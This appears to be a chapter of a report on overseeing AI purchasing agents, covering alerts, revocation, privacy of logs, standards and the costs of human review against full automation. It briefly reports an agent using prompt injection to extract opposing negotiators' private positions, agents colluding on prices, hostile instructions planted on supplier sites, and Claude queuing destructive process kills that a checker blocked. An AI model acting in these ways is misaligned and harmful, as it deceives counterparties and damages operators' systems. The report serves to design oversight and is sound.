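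**Alerts** depend on real-time monitoring, which Chan and colleagues (2024) recommend mainly for violations of clear rules, such as exceeding a spending cap or leaking sensitive data. They suggest that whoever runs an agent could hold unusually large transactions until the user approves them, as banks do when they suspect fraud. Suppose an agent places a €500 order every five seconds, and an employee takes ten minutes to respond to an alert. If the agent keeps running, it will place another 120 orders, worth €60,000. The harness should therefore pause the agent before sending the alert.

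Some patterns are invisible to any one company. If the agents of several valve makers raised their prices together, each quotation might look reasonable on its own. Chan and colleagues suggest combining information about many agents to detect such collusion, although companies would have to reveal much more to whoever combines it.

**Revocation** does not always take effect immediately, because the agent already holds the signed mandate. A seller that checks only the signature and expiry date will accept the mandate even after the employee has cancelled it. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task, which limits the damage if a cancellation doesn't reach everyone. AAIF describes a shopper who can revoke an agent's remaining authority at any time, but presents this as something the protocols would allow if they worked together.

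In an emergency, the department should block its own agent's tool calls, cancel the payment credential at the bank, and tell suppliers which orders to hold. Canceling the credential stops any sub-agent that uses it. For orders that have already gone through, Chan and colleagues (2025) propose agreeing in advance on when to reverse them, for example if an independent party finds that one company's agent hijacked the other's. They expect some sellers to resist, because orders that may be undone make demand hard to predict. Easy reversals could also lead buyers to watch their agents less carefully.

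### Who else can watch

The records a company uses to trace its own agent can also reveal the company's activities to others. Chan and colleagues (2024) warn that as agents take over more of people's work, information about agents may amount to information about their users. Agents may also be easier to monitor than people, because a few providers run many of them, and those providers or governments could abuse their access. A log of the orders placed by the purchasing department's agent, for example, could reveal the company's stock levels, its suppliers and a product it hasn't announced.

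Identifiers also create a security risk. Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that leaked activity logs could help attackers choose valuable targets. An attacker who learned which suppliers' sites an agent visits most often could plant hostile instructions there.

Their 2024 paper recommends collecting less when the risk is lower and limiting who can see what. A regulator might receive totals for a whole industry, while an investigator would have to show a compelling need before seeing a named user's records. For valve orders, the department could likewise give suppliers only the part of a log that concerns their own deliveries.

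AP2 builds in some of this restraint. The agent must disclose only the limits needed to check a particular purchase, and the budget is in the Payment Mandate, which is meant for those who handle the payment. So Hartmann needn't learn that the department would have spent €500 on a €408 order. But AP2 allows one company to play several roles. If Hartmann processes its own payments, it may see the limit and remember it when the two companies next negotiate prices.

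A company that decides which agents to recognise can also shut others out. Chan and colleagues (2024) worry that if useful services accept only agents from certified providers, users will have to choose those providers, even if the providers log too much or serve some languages badly. In 2025 they added that dominant companies could benefit from identifiers that don't work with competitors' systems. A small valve maker might lose orders just because its agent came from an unrecognised vendor.

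Early mistakes in agent protocols may also be hard to correct. Chan and colleagues (2025) compare these protocols with the internet's routing protocol, which lets any network announce a route without proving that it has one. Because of this, a Pakistani internet provider that tried to block YouTube within the country in 2008 accidentally took it down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a version that verifies these announcements, because the benefits depend on many of them switching.

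These concerns support open standards, and the industry has moved some way towards them. The FIDO Alliance now has the Verifiable Intent specification as well as AP2. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports that the three payment companies are trying to make their systems work together. But large companies still lead much of the work. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair its group on authenticating agents. Small suppliers therefore have reason to ask who will certify their agents and at what price, although leadership by large companies is common in technical standards and doesn't show that the results will be unfair.

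Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest voluntary standards, open-source software for identifiers and a non-profit certifier modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates. They also suggest requiring identifiers only for high-risk services. A purchasing department could follow this advice by accepting price lists from any agent but requiring a verified identifier before it pays a supplier's agent.

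## Weighing the cost of review against the gains of full automation

When a purchasing department asks a person to confirm an order, it pays for that person's time and the supplier waits. Companies that have fully automated such steps report savings, though many of the figures come from firms that sell the software or that tried it where it was easiest.

### What automated negotiation has gained

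The best-known case predates today's agents. In early 2021, Walmart tried a chatbot from Pactum on 89 suppliers in Canada that sold it goods for use in its stores, such as shopping carts. The chatbot asked for better payment terms and offered to soften Walmart's right to end the contract. According to *Chatbot Negotiations*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, it reached a deal with 64% of the suppliers, took 11 days on average and saved Walmart 1.5%. By late 2022, after Walmart had extended it to three more countries, it was reaching deals with 68% of suppliers and saving 3%.

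These savings came from having the chatbot negotiate contracts that no one had been negotiating, rather than from replacing human negotiators. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about 20% of its deals with them were standard contracts left unnegotiated because hiring more buyers would have cost more than it gained. The chatbot also had little freedom. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* explains that buyers defined the acceptable trade-offs before stepping out, and that the tool's outcomes were deterministic, so it couldn't surprise them. In that respect it was closer to electronic data interchange than to an agent that writes its own emails.

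The size of the saving is uncertain too. MIT Sloan Management Review puts Walmart's average saving at 7% to 10%, while Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* attributes a figure of 3% to Pactum. Part of the gap may reflect Walmart's move to larger suppliers. Any figure also depends on an estimate of what the company would otherwise have paid.

A later pilot at the German retailer Otto Group covered about €24 million of spending. *How 3 Companies Digitized Their Procurement Processes* (Van Hoek and Lacity, 2025) reports that nearly 65% of the invited suppliers took part and that 70% of those closed a deal. That is about 45% of the suppliers Otto invited. Otto limited the risk by choosing less strategic goods and suppliers that it paid between €100,000 and €250,000 a year.

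Agreement rate is a poor measure of success because an agent can achieve a high rate by accepting whatever the supplier asks. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulation in which language models run a business for a year, every model's agreement rate was close to the maximum. The models differed in how much of the bargaining range they kept, scoring between 0.60 and 0.81, compared with 0.50 for taking the supplier's first offer.

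Sellers and consultants publish larger numbers. Vertice (2026), announcing its own negotiation agent for software purchases, claims average savings of 18% and purchases completed 15 days sooner. A saving measured from a seller's opening price would look large even if any buyer could have obtained it. Bain & Company's *The rise of autonomous, intelligent procurement* cites extra savings of 3% to 7% from the firm's own experience and projected savings of up to $180 million from a single system. Neither company's figures are a sound basis for a department's budget.

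Leading companies in AI-run supplier negotiation still differ on whether a person must approve the final agreement. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, report that Walmart lets AI settle replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval, while the shipping company Maersk has an expert approve the final agreement. Maersk probably loses little of the benefit of automation this way, because most of the labour in a negotiation is in the bargaining, and reading the result takes far less time.

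### Experiments that compared AI with people

Randomised experiments give better evidence, because they show what would have happened if a person had done the work. In one, a recruitment firm assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports that applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. More of them started the job and stayed in it, and they were no less productive.

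This is a strong result for automating the interview, but human recruiters still evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire in all three groups, according to an earlier abstract by Jabarian (2025). eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, and that technical faults disrupted roughly 7% of them. A company that counted only the interviewers' hours would overstate its savings.

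Results from debt collection are mixed. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* that AI callers were substantially less effective than people at getting late borrowers to pay. Handing the calls to people after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later these borrowers had repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those whom people had called from the start. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* describes two other field experiments, in which AI agents outperformed human collectors by 49% to 94% when the emotion they displayed suited the situation. The borrowers in these experiments didn't know they were dealing with AI. Because results differ this much on one task, no general percentage will apply to purchasing.

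### More code and fewer interruptions

Anthropic reports that with auto mode, Claude Code's automatic checker, the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. It also reports that among business customers that have adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes).

The first figure mostly confirms that the feature works as intended, since removing prompts lengthens the time between them. The second is closer to a business result, but these users chose auto mode and may differ from those who didn't. Developers who give agents a lot of work have the most prompts to avoid. If they were already submitting ten pull requests a week while their colleagues submitted eight, they would be 25% ahead before turning on auto mode. Teams with good automated tests may also switch sooner, and they can probably finish more work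 with or without prompts.

A count of pull requests doesn't show whether the code was any good. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about a similar report of high output, which didn't include how deeply people reviewed the code or how many defects escaped. It adds that review capacity doesn't grow just because agents produce more.

The customers Anthropic interviewed about auto mode are enthusiastic about it, but they still keep a person involved in steps that are hard to undo. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A cloud engineer at Gusto verifies every tool call that touches live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic selected these customers, so they aren't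 typical.

### What McKinsey counted

The most quoted figure for the cost of human oversight comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, published in summer 2026. Oversight often makes up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer service AI agent, and tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, make up 20% to 25%.

Variable costs are those that rise with each task. The percentages leave out the computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, which McKinsey counts as fixed costs, so they don't mean that oversight takes three-quarters of a bank's total spending on its agent. For oversight of customer onboarding, McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10% to 20% of runs, rather than approve every step.

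Oversight's share of the cost can also rise without anyone doing more work. Suppose a task costs $1, with 75 cents going to oversight and 25 cents to tokens. If the price of tokens falls by 80%, the task costs 80 cents and oversight's share rises from 75% to 94%.

The cost of review may be modest. In another McKinsey example, an agent that onboards 2,500 customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number of customers adds about $5,000, or $2 per additional customer. If oversight makes up 70% to 75% of that $2 and experts review 10% to 20% of runs, each review costs roughly $7 to $15, though this estimate combines figures for slightly different tasks. McKinsey also estimates that the full cost of opening an account could fall from $50–$150 to $10–$30, with two to four teams still providing oversight. That estimate is based on industry benchmarks, not measured results, but it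 suggests that a company can keep its reviewers and still eliminate most of the cost of opening an account.

Removing human reviewers wouldn't remove all the checking. McKinsey's *Is that AI agent worth it?* attributes about 60% of an agentic task's cost to refining answers, which includes checking and repairing them.

### How much of a purchase can run alone

Purchasing records show why it is hard to reduce human involvement without losing quality. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) analysed 251,734 purchases by a multinational company. They marked a step as suitable for an agent if the records held enough similar cases, employees had usually done the same thing next, and the sums were not too large. At one setting of these criteria, 72.2% of steps qualified, but only 49.6% of purchases qualified from start to finish, because a purchase needs a person if even one step is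 difficult. The least predictable steps included changes to approvals and cancelled goods receipts.

They then simulated a simple agent on later purchases from the same records. At a strict setting, it handed 3.02 steps per purchase to people, and 55.6% of purchases were free of agent errors. At a looser setting, it handed over 1.90 steps, and the error-free share fell to 45.2%. If each of those steps takes £2 of someone's time, the looser setting saves £22,400 on 10,000 purchases, but 1,040 more of them contain an error. The looser setting saves money overall only if such an error costs less than about £21.50 on average.

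The simulation assumes that employees were always right, so it counts any departure from what they did as an error. Its agent also chose the most common next step without reading any invoices, so a current agent should do much better. There would still be a gap between the share of steps automated and the share of purchases automated from start to finish, so a company told that 72% of steps are automated should also ask how many orders went through without human involvement.

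### One month of orders

This example shows how these costs combine, using assumed figures chosen to match the £5,000 invoice used earlier. The purchasing agent places 10,000 orders a month. Twenty of them are harmful, and each costs the company £5,000 if it goes through. The department can review no orders, check every order quickly for £2 each, or use software to pick out the 500 riskiest and spend £10 reviewing each. Those 500 include 16 of the 20 harmful orders.

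For each design, the monthly cost is

(orders reviewed × cost per review) + £5,000 × (20 − harmful orders reviewed × catch rate)

| Design | Catch rate | Cost of review | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | None | £0 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Quick look at every order | 13.6% | £20,000 | £86,400 | £106,400 |
| Careful review of the riskiest 500 | 75.8% | £5,000 | £39,360 | £44,360 |

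On these numbers, the department would do best to have reviewers check a few orders carefully. Having no reviewers would be the second-best option, and having them glance at every order would be the worst of the three. But careful reviewers would probably catch less than 75.8% of the harmful orders here, because only 3.2% of the riskiest 500 orders are harmful, compared with half the requests in the study that produced that rate.

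### When each design wins

The next table gives both kinds of review the same catch rate and changes nothing else.

| Catch rate | No review | Every order at £2 | Riskiest 500 at £10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £100,000 | £115,000 | £101,000 |
| 13.6% | £100,000 | £106,400 | £94,120 |
| 50% | £100,000 | £70,000 | £65,000 |
| 75.8% | £100,000 | £44,200 | £44,360 |
| 90% | £100,000 | £30,000 | £33,000 |

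Reviewing the riskiest 500 orders costs less overall than no review once the catch rate exceeds 6.25%, while the threshold for reviewing everything is 20%. Above 75%, reviewing everything becomes the cheapest design because it can also catch the four harmful orders that the software overlooked. But people would have to be as careful in 10,000 quick reviews as in 500 long ones. If each order took £10 of reviewers' time, the reviews alone would cost £100,000. In Turan's simulation, a tiring reviewer let more harm through when every action needed approval, which is another reason to doubt that the catch rate would hold.

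How well the software selects orders for review matters as much as how carefully people review them. With a catch rate of 75.8%, the total is £44,360 if the 500 selected orders include 16 harmful ones, £74,680 if they include eight, and £89,840 if they include four. If the software picks no better than chance, the 500 include one harmful order and the total is £101,210, slightly worse than no review. The department therefore has to test the software's ranking as well as the reviewers, for example by checking where it ranks planted orders.

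**Wrongful refusals** add the most cost when people review every order. The people who caught 75.8% of harmful requests also refused 14.2% of harmless ones. At that rate, reviewing only the riskiest 500 orders would produce about 69 wrongful refusals. These would raise the total to about £47,100 at £40 each, or £58,100 at £200 each, still far below the £100,000 for no review. Reviewing all 10,000 orders would produce about 1,417 wrongful refusals, which even at £40 each would raise the total from £44,200 to about £100,900, slightly more than no review.

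**Delay** works in the same way, because every order under review waits. Leaving refusals aside, careful review of 500 orders saves £55,640 compared with no review, so it stays worthwhile until waiting costs more than about £111 per order. Most orders can wait an afternoon at no cost. But if one in fifty is for a part that a stopped machine needs, and the wait costs £6,000, the average is £120 per order and skipping review becomes cheaper. A fast lane for urgent orders would solve this, provided that the factory judges urgency from its own records and not from suppliers' emails, because fraudsters often claim urgency.

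The department could also let the software refuse the 500 riskiest orders without asking anyone. It would lose £20,000 on the four harmful orders outside that group and wrongly refuse 484 harmless ones. At £40 per wrongful refusal, the total is £39,360, which is less than careful review costs. Review becomes the less expensive option once a wrongful refusal costs more than about £59. Reviewers can tell the 16 harmful orders from the 484 harmless ones, but the company may not need them to do so if mistaken refusals are cheap.

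### Losses that the sum leaves out

The calculation includes only the department's own losses. Suppose a mistaken order costs £5,000, but £4,700 of that falls on the supplier, which has cut the steel and can't resell it. The department loses only £300. Careful review would cost the department £5,000 a month and save it about £3,600, so dropping the reviews would make sense for the department, even though the two companies together would lose over £60,000 a month that the reviews could have prevented. Courts sometimes make the company that caused such losses pay for them. Pal and Bhattacharya cite Air Canada, which was held liable after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares.

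The gains a company measures can come at another company's expense. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, about 120,000 of which are covered in the paper *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). One of the high performers used prompt injection to trick opposing agents into revealing their private negotiating positions. A purchasing department that tracked only savings would record a deal won this way as a success.

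The sum also assumes that harmful orders arrive a few at a time. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes for eleven months, then an update causes it to misread pack sizes and place 240 harmful orders in one afternoon. The average over the year is still 20 a month, but the company loses £1.2 million at once. Software can repeat a mistake quickly. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The automatic checker flagged the commands before they ran.

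The sum understates the value of review against errors of this kind, because an employee who catches one bad order can stop the agent before it places the rest. If each decision were independent, an employee with a 13.6% catch rate would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of the first twenty. The real chance is probably lower, since whatever misled the employee about the first order would also mislead them about the second. A limit on orders per hour is more dependable than review and costs almost nothing.

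The value of being able to explain a decision is harder to price. Revilla and Saenz report that Dell and Walmart both saw stronger adoption of their tools once the tools showed how they reached decisions. Human approval doesn't guarantee an explanation, because an employee who approved 400 orders without examining them can't say why any one of them was right. A fixed rule can provide a better explanation, since "a usual part, from an approved supplier, for under £500" is a complete reason. People are more useful for explaining unusual choices, such as dropping a supplier of ten years, provided they examined the evidence when deciding.

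### Where full automation is the better choice

Review costs more than it saves when mistakes cost little to fix. With the catch rate and selection assumed above, careful review of 500 orders pays only if a harmful order costs more than about £412. If 20 of a month's 10,000 routine reorders are wrong, and each costs £50 to put right because the supplier takes the goods back, the company loses £1,000 a month without review. Careful review of the riskiest 500 raises the total cost, including the mistakes it misses, to about £5,400. Even a perfect reviewer who checked every order at £2 each would cost £20,000 to save £1,000. Review would also take up attention that the department needs for larger orders.

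McKinsey similarly expects less need for oversight where a workflow is highly predictable, has few variables and faces few compliance demands. Forrester's *B2B Will Be The Proving Ground For Agentic Payments* predicts that payments between businesses will suit agents early, because they already run within approval rules and established relationships. This is a forecast, but the reasoning is sound for a company with good approval rules.

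A transaction's small size isn't enough to justify skipping review. Someone must also be able to reverse the action before others rely on it, which is possible for most valves still on a shelf but seldom for an email. The agent's total spending also needs a limit that it can't raise, such as one set by a mandate or the bank. Otherwise, a faulty agent could place a thousand mistaken £50 orders overnight. The company that skips review should pay for the errors or agree with its suppliers beforehand on who will.

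Under those conditions, the department can let the agent reorder usual parts by itself and read a random sample of the orders, as it does with the agent's emails. At £10 per order read, a sample of 50 costs £500 a month. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, the department would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one bad order in that month's sample, and could then start reviewing orders again.
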